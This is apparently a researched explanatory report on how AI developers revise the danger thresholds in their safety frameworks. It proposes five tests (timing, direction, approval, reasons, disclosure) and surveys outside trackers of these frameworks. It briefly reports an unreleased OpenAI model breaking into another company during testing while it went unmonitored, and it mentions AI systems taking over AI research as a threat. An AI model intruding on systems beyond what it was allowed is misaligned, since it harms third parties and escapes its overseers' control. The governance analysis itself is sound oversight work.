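# Telling legitimate revision of AI danger thresholds from goalpost shifting

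## Danger thresholds and why developers revise them

In a safety framework, an AI developer describes the model capabilities it considers severely dangerous and states what it will do when one of its models reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published such frameworks.

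The catastrophic dangers at issue are biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. For each danger it covers, a framework typically describes a level of capability, called a danger threshold, at which the developer should apply stated safeguards or halt. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

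Developers also revise their thresholds. Seven of the twelve have issued nineteen revisions between them. Anthropic issued one in May 2025, the same month it first activated the safeguards the revision concerned. Such a change may correct a mistake, or it may release the developer from a promise just as the promise becomes hard to keep. An outsider often cannot tell which from the new text alone.

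### From a test result to a consequence

A framework's requirements are conditional. Looking back in its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Zhu credits Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with setting out the idea in these terms. In practice the reasoning has four steps, illustrated here with a model that might give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon.

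The developer starts with a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Cheap evaluations ask the model about biology and laboratory work, while expensive ones are wet-lab trials, in which people do real laboratory work with access to the model.

Next the developer compares the results with the danger threshold, which requires judgement. The threshold describes a real-world event, such as a novice getting closer to a weapon, and developers can't stage that event, so every test is a proxy. Some developers write the proxy into their policy. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, for example, used a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as its trigger. Others leave their own experts to judge how a score relates to the threshold.

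If the model has crossed the line, the required safeguards apply. Anthropic groups these into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the tier for this example is ASL-3. One half of ASL-3 guards against misuse by people with fairly modest resources and expertise. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers for it: access controls, classifiers that filter prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters. The other half secures the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can run the model without any filters.

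The last step is the consequence, which matters when the model is ready and the safeguards are not. Without it, a developer would face no penalty for failing to follow the earlier steps. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its ability to build larger models grew faster than its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

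Danger thresholds do affect safeguards in practice. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 a model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Frameworks also cover who inside the company decides, what it publishes and which outsiders may check the work. In some recent versions, these provisions fill most of the document. For example, the main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, periodic risk reports and governance.

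### Four ways to loosen one policy

A revision can change the wording of the threshold, the test used as a proxy for it, the required safeguards, or the consequence of crossing it. Changing any one of these can change what the developer is allowed to do.

Suppose a developer's policy names five hard steps in making a biological weapon. Its new model scores 70% on exam questions about two of those steps and does badly on the other three. The developer has built its misuse filters and secured the weights against outside hackers, but it hasn't finished protecting them against dishonest employees. Under the original policy, the model has crossed the threshold and the release must wait. Each row of the table changes only one of the policy's four parts.

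| Part that moves | Original policy | Revised policy | Why the release can now go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold wording | The model can guide a novice through any of the five steps | The model can guide a novice through all five steps | The model manages two steps, so it is below the threshold |
| Proxy test | A score of 60% on a step's questions counts as being able to guide it | The mark rises to 80% | The model now counts as unable to guide any step |
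| Required safeguards | Filters, plus weight security against hackers and dishonest employees | Filters, plus weight security against hackers | The developer already meets the reduced list |
| Consequence | No release until the safeguards are in place | Release allowed if management judges interim measures sufficient | Management approves interim measures |

The model is equally capable in every row. Changes to the wording or the test alter the verdict on whether the model is dangerous. Changes to the safeguards or the consequence alter only what follows from that verdict, so a reader who watches only the thresholds will miss them. A developer can also change any of these parts to tighten its policy, for example by lowering the exam mark to 40% and changing nothing else.

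The proxy test is probably the hardest of the four for outsiders to follow, because a developer can sometimes change it without editing the framework. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy includes a small example. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy with tasks it considered a stronger test, and it conceded that an ambiguity in the text could have required a policy update first.

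Meta changed what happens when a model reaches its "high" risk threshold. Under version 1.1 of its framework, the instruction was "Do not release". Version 2, from April 2026, replaced this with "Deploy with mitigations" and allows external release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its protections reduce the risk to moderate. Meta's change log records the replacement. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because the old text already had Meta working to reduce the risk to moderate. Zhu codes the change as a weakening that also contains some strengthening.

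### The case for revising, and the case against

The best argument for revision is that companies were guessing when they wrote the first frameworks. When Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023, language models were, in its description, essentially chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long sequences of actions unprompted. Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Outdated rules can be too lax as well as too strict. Before that decision, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into another company during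 testing, and OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests can no longer support an argument that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high either, because answering questions about pathogens is much easier than making one. Anthropic supported a wet-lab trial to resolve this but found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. A developer in this position has to change its tests, whether or not it also wants to change its threshold.

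Developers also revise thresholds when their threat models improve. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how, and at which point an AI system would help them, and a better one can show that a threshold measures the wrong thing. Anthropic gave this reason for revising two thresholds in 2026, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research, each time "to better track the threat model of concern". That may well be true, but a developer could say the same about a revision made for convenience.

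Some early protections turned out to be misdirected. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. After a year, the company concluded that this interval encouraged rushed tests, which can miss a model's capabilities, and changed it to six months. The policy also called for a safety buffer so that evaluations would give warning well before a model reached a threshold, but the company found that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. Most of this evidence comes from developers, who benefit from more latitude. Still, some mistakes were to be expected in rules written in 2023 for models that nobody had yet built.

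One objection to revision is that a rule the developer can change whenever it binds is no constraint. Anthropic hoped that its policy would be an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and would hurry to build them. That works only while staff believe the launch will wait for the safeguards. Once they expect management to amend the rule instead, they no longer feel that pressure, even if the rule hasn't changed yet. Zhu argues that nobody, including outsiders, can hold a developer to a standard that it can revise without anyone noticing.

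A threshold written years ahead is likely to be crude, because the developer does not yet know what its models will look like. It is also likely to be impartial, because the developer does not know which of its products the threshold will delay. A developer that rewrites a threshold after finishing a model can draw on far better evidence, but it also knows how each possible wording would affect that model's release.

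A developer can err by keeping a bad threshold, which either delays a harmless model or misses a dangerous one, or by abandoning a good threshold and releasing a model it was meant to hold back. Making revision harder reduces the second error but increases the first. The developer loses time and sales when a threshold is too strict, while much of the risk from dropping a sound one falls on people who had no part in the decision. This is a reason to look harder at revisions that loosen a policy, but not to presume them wrong.

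A recalibration corrects a threshold or safeguard based on better knowledge, and the developer would have made it whether or not its current model had crossed the threshold. Goalpost shifting is a revision the developer makes because the old rule would have restricted it. The difference depends on what the developer would have done in other circumstances. Outsiders cannot observe that, so they have to judge from indirect signs such as the timing of the change and the reasons given for it.

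Planning for revision from the start is one way to ease the conflict. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal of late November 2026 for industry-wide limits on AI capability. Developers could adjust these limits as confidence in safety techniques grows, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Much depends on who decides that confidence has grown. OpenAI wants common standards to replace each company's own, and so at least concedes that a developer is poorly placed to judge this alone.

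### Versions from 2023 to 2026

Zhu's inventory, whose latest entries date from July 2026, gives the following sequence for the seven developers that have revised their frameworks.

| Developer and framework | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
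| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023); 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 February 2025); first final version (20 August 2025); renamed version (30 December 2025); latest listed version (30 June 2026) |
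| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 February 2025); 2 (7 April 2026) |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 February 2025); second version (February 2026) |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | First version (17 June 2024); 2.0 (7 July 2026) |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA appear in the inventory with a single version each.

Anthropic's version history still listed 3.4 as the current version of its policy in mid-November 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October the company removed a completed goal from its roadmap, which is separate from the policy and contains no thresholds. OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its framework in August but was still rating models on its existing scale in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* dates that model's release to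 5 November.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and had delayed that training from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the decision but does not mention a new version of the policy. If there was none, Anthropic tightened its required safeguards through the essay alone.

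## Five tests for judging a revision

To tell a recalibration from goalpost shifting, one has to judge whether the developer would have changed the rule in the same way if the current model had fallen on the other side of the threshold.

In the earlier invented example, a developer's policy treats a score of 60% on exam questions about a weapon-making step as a sign of danger. Its model scores 70%, and the developer raises the threshold to 80%. Would it have changed the threshold if the model had scored 50%? It might have if its biologists had already concluded that 60% was too low, but probably not if they started looking for flaws in the exam only after seeing the score.

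Even the people who made the change may not know the answer, because a team eager to release a model can sincerely convince itself that the old rule was a mistake. The score may also explain only part of the change. The developer might have raised the mark to 65% anyway, but gone to 80% only because of the score.

Outsiders can judge a revision by asking when the developer changed the rule, whether the change made it stricter or looser, who approved the change, what reasons the developer gave, and whether the developer told readers what had changed.

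### Timing

One test is whether the developer settled the new text before it had results from the relevant evaluation for any model the text would affect. If it did, nobody could have shaped the text to fit those results.

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, hospital stays and pain scores, and researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk that a useless drug will appear to affect any one of them. If a trial measures twelve unrelated outcomes, the chance that a useless drug will appear to affect at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A researcher who chooses which outcome to report after seeing the data could then present that lucky result as evidence that the drug works. To prevent this, researchers are supposed to name their outcomes in a protocol or public registry before the trial starts.

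Many don't keep to what they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each report with the plans on record from before the trial. The reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 primary outcomes, the ones a trial chiefly exists to test, and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. (An earlier count from the same project, which *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites, gave 354 missing outcomes and 357 silent additions.)

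Such switches are not always self-serving, so a late change is a warning sign rather than proof. Goldacre and colleagues cite a systematic review that included eight studies of the effect of switching, which favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often could not see every outcome the researchers had measured.

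Drug regulators allow some changes during a trial. The US regulator set out the limits in its ICH E9 guidance (FDA, 1998), which two other agencies also endorsed. The limits depend on blinding, which keeps the people running a trial from knowing which patients received the drug. A sponsor may change who can enter the trial, or enlarge it because patients vary more than expected, if it keeps the blind intact and records the change in a protocol amendment. It may also revise its plan for analysing the data, but it should finish the revision before breaking the blind and formally record the dates of both steps. Newer international guidance, quoted in ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), also calls for documented rules on who may see unblinded information.

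AI developers have no equivalent of the blinding in clinical trials. Their staff can test early versions of a model months before its release, use it in their own work, and extrapolate from its predecessors. A revision that appears two months before a launch may look early to the public and still come after the results that prompted it. This is the main weakness of the timing test. A developer could help by publishing the day it settled the text and the day it first ran the relevant test on the model, like the pair of dates that trial sponsors record. It could also give a time-stamped draft to an outside party. If it publishes neither date, outsiders should record the timing as unknown, even when the revision came well before the launch.

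The test can also be unfair to an honest developer, because people often discover that a rule is defective by applying it to a real model. ICH E9 similarly accepts that interim results may suggest new entry criteria. A developer in this position can separate the correction from the benefit by holding the model it has already tested to the old rule and applying the new one from the next model onwards. That would cause a delay, but accepting the delay is good evidence that the developer would have made the change anyway.

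### Direction

A stricter rule needs little defence, because a developer rarely gains by binding itself more tightly, but a looser rule needs more. Similarly, under FDA trial guidance, stopping a trial early because the drug works generally requires more evidence than stopping it because the drug is harming patients. A mistaken claim of success can send a useless drug to patients who never joined the trial, and wrongly loosening a danger threshold likewise exposes outsiders to the risk.

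Most revisions change many things at once, so few make a policy stronger or weaker throughout. Zhu therefore traces each commitment from the old version to the new and records whether it became stronger, became weaker, stayed the same, was removed, or now appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu puts new commitments in a separate category. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence. The most binding wording is "will", followed by "aim to", "may" and "recommend", so changing "we will notify" to "we may notify" weakens a commitment even though the act described is the same.

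Suppose the invented developer lowers its exam mark from 60% to 40% and, in the same revision, lets management approve a release with interim safeguards. It can truthfully announce a stricter threshold. But its model scored 70%, above both marks, so the lower mark makes no difference to that model, while the other change allows its release. A reader who judges the revision as a whole will probably call it mixed and miss that only the loosening has any immediate effect. Counting changes would mislead in the same way, since ten new reporting duties do not make up for removing a requirement to pause.

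A revision can strengthen some commitments in one respect and weaken them in another, even when each is judged on its own. Zhu counts these as weakened and flags them as mixed. It is even harder to judge a revision that replaces a number with a phrase such as "substantial help", because the new threshold may be higher or lower than the old one, and only the developer can say which. Zhu treats the loss of a numerical benchmark as a weakening, which seems right because the developer can now decide after the fact what the phrase covers.

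Requiring more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten it is open to serious objections. Early rules contain mistakes, and a developer that expects criticism for correcting them may write vaguer rules from the start. Worse, a developer that cannot change a bad threshold may feel pressure to conclude that its model has not reached it, which would corrupt the evaluation as well as the policy. The direction of a revision should therefore affect only how much evidence it needs, so that a developer can still loosen a rule if it shows a good reason and the revision passes the other tests.

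### Approval

The people who approve a revision may stand to gain from it. A chief executive answers for revenue and release dates. A board is less directly involved in releases, but its directors are usually responsible for the company's commercial success too. An independent trust or an outside body can have members with no stake in the release.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve developers' frameworks and found that only Anthropic had a clear oversight body of this kind. However, being consulted does not give the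 Trust the power to veto changes.

Power over a release also differs from power over the rules for releases. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows its board to reverse management's decisions. The board can therefore stop a launch that breaks the rules, but an outsider can't tell from this alone who may change them. Anthropic's first policy had a similar gap. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces a passage in which the company committed to having its safeguards "validated publicly or by disinterested experts" and to giving its board and the Trust enough oversight to identify non-compliance. Those commitments concern whether the company follows its policy, but a change to the policy could permit what was previously a violation.

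Drug trials show how independent approval can work. For many trials, especially those of major public health significance, the FDA text recommends an external committee that monitors the results and advises the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop. The committee should write or approve the rules for stopping early. It should also have written procedures and keep records of every meeting, including the interim results it saw. Others can review these records once the trial is over. If the sponsor's employees sit on the committee, the procedures should specify whether they can vote.

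A revision passes the approval test if a body with no stake in the release had the power to refuse it. Even then, formal independence may mean little if the developer chooses the body's members, pays them, and controls what they see. A body can also endorse a standard without enforcing it. The five medical journals in Goldacre and colleagues' study had all endorsed the rules on reporting outcomes, but they published only 23 of the 58 letters that pointed out breaches, and two journals rejected every letter. The best remedy is for the developer to publish what the approving body saw and what it asked to change, so that readers can tell scrutiny from a formality. A record of the body sending a proposal back for changes is more reassuring than a string of unanimous approvals.

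Outside approval also takes time, and a newly found danger may require a change within days. Developers can avoid most of this problem by letting stricter rules take effect at once and making only looser ones wait for approval.

### Reasons

Almost any developer can give a reason for a revision, so it matters whether the reason is specific, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it explains the timing of the change.

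Suppose the invented developer says it raised its exam mark "to reflect our improved understanding of the risk". Nobody could show that claim to be false. Suppose it instead publishes a laboratory study in which novices with access to models scoring between 60% and 75% did no better than novices with ordinary internet access. Other biologists can criticise the study's design and try to repeat it. The study also bears on the counterfactual question. Its finding concerns what the exam measures, so it would have been a reason to raise the mark even if the developer's own model had scored 50%.

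It often helps to check when the reason for a revision first applied. If the developer says that 60% was always an arbitrary threshold, that may be true, but it was equally true when the company chose the figure, so it doesn't explain why the company acted in the week the model scored 70%. A study published last month can explain the timing. People do notice old flaws late, so a long-standing reason doesn't prove goalpost shifting, but the developer should then tell readers what drew its attention to the flaw.

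Competition is a different kind of reason. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the non-profit evaluation group was known as ARC Evals, said that a careful developer could continue scaling if pausing would merely let reckless ones overtake it. But the developer should tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. A developer that cites competition concedes that the risk remains, while one that cites a miscalibrated threshold claims that the risk was smaller than the rule implied. These claims need different evidence, and a revision that doesn't distinguish them makes both harder to check.

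A developer may give a persuasive reason for a revision that isn't its real reason. It can commission studies only of the rules it would like to relax, or publish only the respectable part of its motives. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately avoided this problem by checking whether researchers had declared their changes, without judging the reasons. That approach would leave out too much for danger thresholds, but reviewers can check for selective reasoning by asking what else the stated reason implies. If exam scores overstate the danger in biology, they may overstate it in cyberattacks too, or the developer should explain why they don't. If a developer applies an argument only to the threshold its model has just crossed, that argument is probably not its real reason for the revision.

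Some evidence, particularly about biological weapons, is too dangerous to publish. The developer can show it to an independent specialist, who reports publicly on whether it supports the change. A revision should not pass this test if the developer only says that the evidence is confidential.

### Disclosure

A revision passes the disclosure test if a reader of the developer's own account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu uses this test to classify each change as announced, partially announced or silent, and bases the silent revision rate on these classifications. An announcement that "we updated our deployment safeguards" would usually count as partial, because readers would know where to look but not whether the safeguards became stronger or weaker.

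A justification, which California law now requires for material modifications, gives the reasons a framework changed but need not list each change. A redline shows every edit, even to punctuation, so readers must work out which edits matter and whether they tighten or loosen the rule. Zhu counts redlined changes as disclosed but acknowledges this drawback. A list of material changes, each marked as tightening or loosening the rule, is more useful for judging a revision than either document. Providing a redline with the list is better still, because readers can check one against the other.

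Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them, and that this ambiguity is most troublesome when the change comes close to a high-stakes release. They also allow that some weakened commitments may have been badly calibrated to begin with, and that a company can simplify a public document while its internal practice gets stricter. An honest developer therefore has its own reason to itemise its changes, because outsiders may otherwise be unable to distinguish it from a dishonest one.

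Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study. After it was under way, they added two measures that were not in their protocol. They declared both in the paper and explained why. One, for example, made their figures comparable with an earlier review. Any reader can see that these measures were added late and discount them. Several journal editors who corresponded with the team seemed not to realise that the reporting rules allow researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare the change.

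Omitting a change from a changelog is weak evidence of motive, since the writer may have forgotten it or thought it minor, and Zhu warns against inferring concealment from an omission. Disclosing a change also doesn't show that it was justified. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic moved away from its commitment to pause in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues credit that change with extensive public reasoning, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to make it. Disclosure mainly makes the other tests possible, because outsiders cannot examine the timing of a change, or the reasons for it, if they do not know about it.

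### Combining the evidence

A worked example shows how much the tests can change a reasonable observer's opinion. All its numbers are invented, because nobody has a collection of revisions with known motives from which to estimate the real frequencies.

Suppose that half of 1,000 changes to safety frameworks are recalibrations and half are goalpost shifts. Suppose also that 10% of the recalibrations and 50% of the goalpost shifts loosen a rule after the developer has seen its model's results, and that an independent body approves 40% of the recalibrations and 10% of the goalpost shifts.

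| What the observer knows | Recalibrations that fit | Goalpost shifts that fit | Probability of recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The change loosened a rule after results | 50 | 250 | 50 ÷ 300 ≈ 17% |
| An independent body also approved it | 20 | 25 | 20 ÷ 45 ≈ 44% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. Learning that the developer loosened a rule after seeing results cuts the probability of an honest correction from 50% to 17%. Independent approval then raises it most of the way back to 50%. Not having that approval would have mattered much less, lowering the probability from 17% to about 12% (30 recalibrations and 225 goalpost shifts), because on these numbers most changes of both kinds lack independent approval.

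An observer's conclusion depends as much on their starting estimate as on the evidence. An observer who trusted the developer enough to begin at 80% would end at about 76% after the same two findings, while one who began at 20% would end at about 17%. People who agree on every fact about a revision can therefore disagree sharply, and reasonably, about whether it was legitimate.

The calculation also assumes that independent approval is no more common among late loosenings than among other changes with the same motive. This is doubtful, because a developer that badly wants a late change has a strong incentive to seek approval from a friendly outside body. If 20% of the late goalpost shifts obtained approval, instead of 10%, there would be 50 approved shifts against the same 20 recalibrations, and the probability of a recalibration would be about 29% rather than 44%.

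The reasons and disclosure tests overlap even more, since the same careful policy team is likely to write both the explanation and the changelog. Suppose that recalibrations are three times as likely as goalpost shifts to pass each test. One pass then raises the probability of recalibration from 44% to about 71%, and a second pass, treated as separate evidence, raises it to about 88%. But if every developer that explains its changes also itemises them, the second pass adds no information and the probability stays at about 71%. Passing all five tests may therefore provide only two or three independent pieces of evidence.

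Developers can also read the tests. Once outsiders reward changelogs and well-written reasons, a developer who wants to shift the goalposts will supply both, because they take little effort. Both kinds of revision will then commonly pass those tests, and observers will learn less from a pass. Settling a rule before seeing the results, or giving an outsider the power to refuse, demands much more of a developer, so passes on timing and approval should lose less of their value as evidence.

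### Where the tests come from

Parts of the five tests were published before any developer had revised a framework. In September 2023 METR asked that changes to such a policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way" and that third parties have opportunities to criticise it. That covers disclosure and, in part, timing. Stelling and colleagues call for changelogs with reasons, and Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change with its direction. The approval test has less precedent. It draws on Anthropic's procedure and on general arguments for independent oversight of safety decisions, which barely address revisions.

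The rest is a synthesis, including the counterfactual question the tests are meant to answer, the use of trial guidance to judge timing, the demand for stronger evidence when a threshold is loosened, and the grouping of the five tests with their pass marks. No one has validated the set against revisions whose true motives later became known, so the pass marks can help organise a judgement but cannot replace it.

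### The scoring sheet

Each material change gets its own sheet, even when one document contains several. The direction test comes first because a change that only tightens a rule needs little further review. Failing this test means only that the change loosens something and that the other four results now matter. The marks are not totaled because the tests overlap and some deserve more weight than others.

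"Unknown" means the public record does not settle the matter, and an observer should not guess that the result is a fail. But the developer has most of the missing facts, so if many results are unknown, it is fair to criticize how the developer made the change.

On a sheet for the invented developer's new exam mark, the revision would fail on timing and direction, because the company raised the mark after seeing the score and applied it to the same model. If the company's board signed off, the revision would partly pass on approval. If the company published the laboratory study and announced the change plainly, the revision would pass on reasons and disclosure. The judgment would then depend on the study, and above all on whether the company began it before the score came in.

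| Test | Pass | Partial | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer settled the text before it had results from the relevant test, or exempted the model it had already tested | It had only early or indirect results | It had the results and applied the new text to that model | The developer has not published the dates needed to tell |
| Direction | The change tightens the commitment | It tightens the commitment in one respect and loosens it in another | It loosens or removes the commitment, moves it out of the framework, or replaces a definite line with discretion | The old or new text is unavailable |
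| Approval | A body with no stake in the release had the power to refuse and approved the change | The board approved it, or an independent body gave advice it could not enforce | Management approved it alone | The developer does not say who approved it |
| Reasons | The published reasons are specific and checkable, and explain why the change came now | They are specific, but outsiders cannot check them or they applied equally to the old version | The developer gave no reasons, or only general ones | The developer's explanation is no longer available |
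| Disclosure | The developer's account identifies the change and its direction | It names only the general area, or shows the edit without its direction | It omits the change, or the developer published no account | The account is no longer available |

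## How outside trackers judge revisions

Several outside groups check safety frameworks, but none applies all five tests to each change. A few, such as METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compare the documents without grading them. Most grade the current document. That grade can stay almost the same when a developer drops the one commitment that was about to constrain it, so the grade is weak evidence of whether the latest revision was legitimate.

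### Scoring the text

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, does the most detailed scoring. Its first ratings, in 2024, used a five-point scale and covered everything a developer had made public, including research papers and the reports released with new models. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published a study of the frameworks alone. They narrowed the evidence because a research paper may describe something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a standing promise. Large companies also publish more, which would have raised their scores. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

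The researchers adapted the study's 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. For each criterion, the researchers compare a developer's framework with a checklist and award 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps. A framework earns more for saying "we will" than "we may consider". The researchers gave 780 marks across twelve developers and published their reasoning for each one.

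Under one criterion, a developer earns marks for stating, even if only in words, the most risk it will accept in each area its framework covers. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but sets no limit for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

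The table gives the overall scores, along with the two groups of criteria that bear most on danger thresholds and on who makes decisions.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
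| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best mark found on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The scores look very low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational benchmark, based on industries with decades of practice. The last row gives a fairer standard. A developer that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

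Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it has since replaced. That version scored 50% on the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, a commitment Anthropic largely withdrew in February 2026. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a fall from 50% to zero on that criterion would lower the overall score by 0.5 ÷ 65, or about 0.8 of a percentage point. Marking three other criteria at 25% instead of 50% would lower it more. The real weights are uneven, but even at five times the average weight, the drop would be under four points. An overall score is therefore a poor way to detect a revision, even one that removes a policy's central consequence.

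The marks on single criteria are more useful. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers compared the old and new texts and noted which marks fell. For instance, when xAI changed "would" to "may", its marks fell on several criteria. The two tables of these comparisons list only changes that lowered a mark and don't give the size of the drop, so a reader cannot work out the net effect of either revision. Still, they are direct evidence of the direction in which those marks moved. The researchers call for changelogs because a lower mark does not distinguish adaptation from weakening.

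### Judging practice as well as text

AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman launched in April 2024, covered more than frameworks. He listed actions that AI companies should take and judged how far each company took them. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He gave weight to safety research and to what companies report about their models, which changed the ranking a great deal. He scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, which favours Meta's more detailed text.

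In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one, redoing its content from scratch. In the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant, and another asked why the site had so many numbers if he felt that way. He thought the numbers were much better than nothing, and better than any available substitute.

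Stein-Perlman's close readings are more useful for judging revisions than his percentages. He published one on OpenAI's rewritten framework in April 2025, three days after the company released it. He also ran a companion site that checked companies' reports of dangerous-capability tests, and AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* called it "approximately the only analysis" of its kind. In June 2025 he concluded that those reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. If a report can't establish which side of a threshold a model fell on, an outsider can't tell whether the old rule would have bound the developer.

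The scorecard seems to have lapsed. When the Future of Life Institute described it in July 2026, Stein-Perlman had last updated it on 15 September 2025, and its companion site two weeks earlier. Developers issued twelve of the nineteen revisions in Zhu's inventory after 15 September, the first a week later. So careful outside readings are scarcest for the period in which developers revised most.

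### Logging the edits

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit that began in early 2024, relies on donations and mostly unpaid volunteers. Its Watchtower site logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits, and records apparent violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher groups the project's findings by whether companies evade their rules, ignore them or change them.

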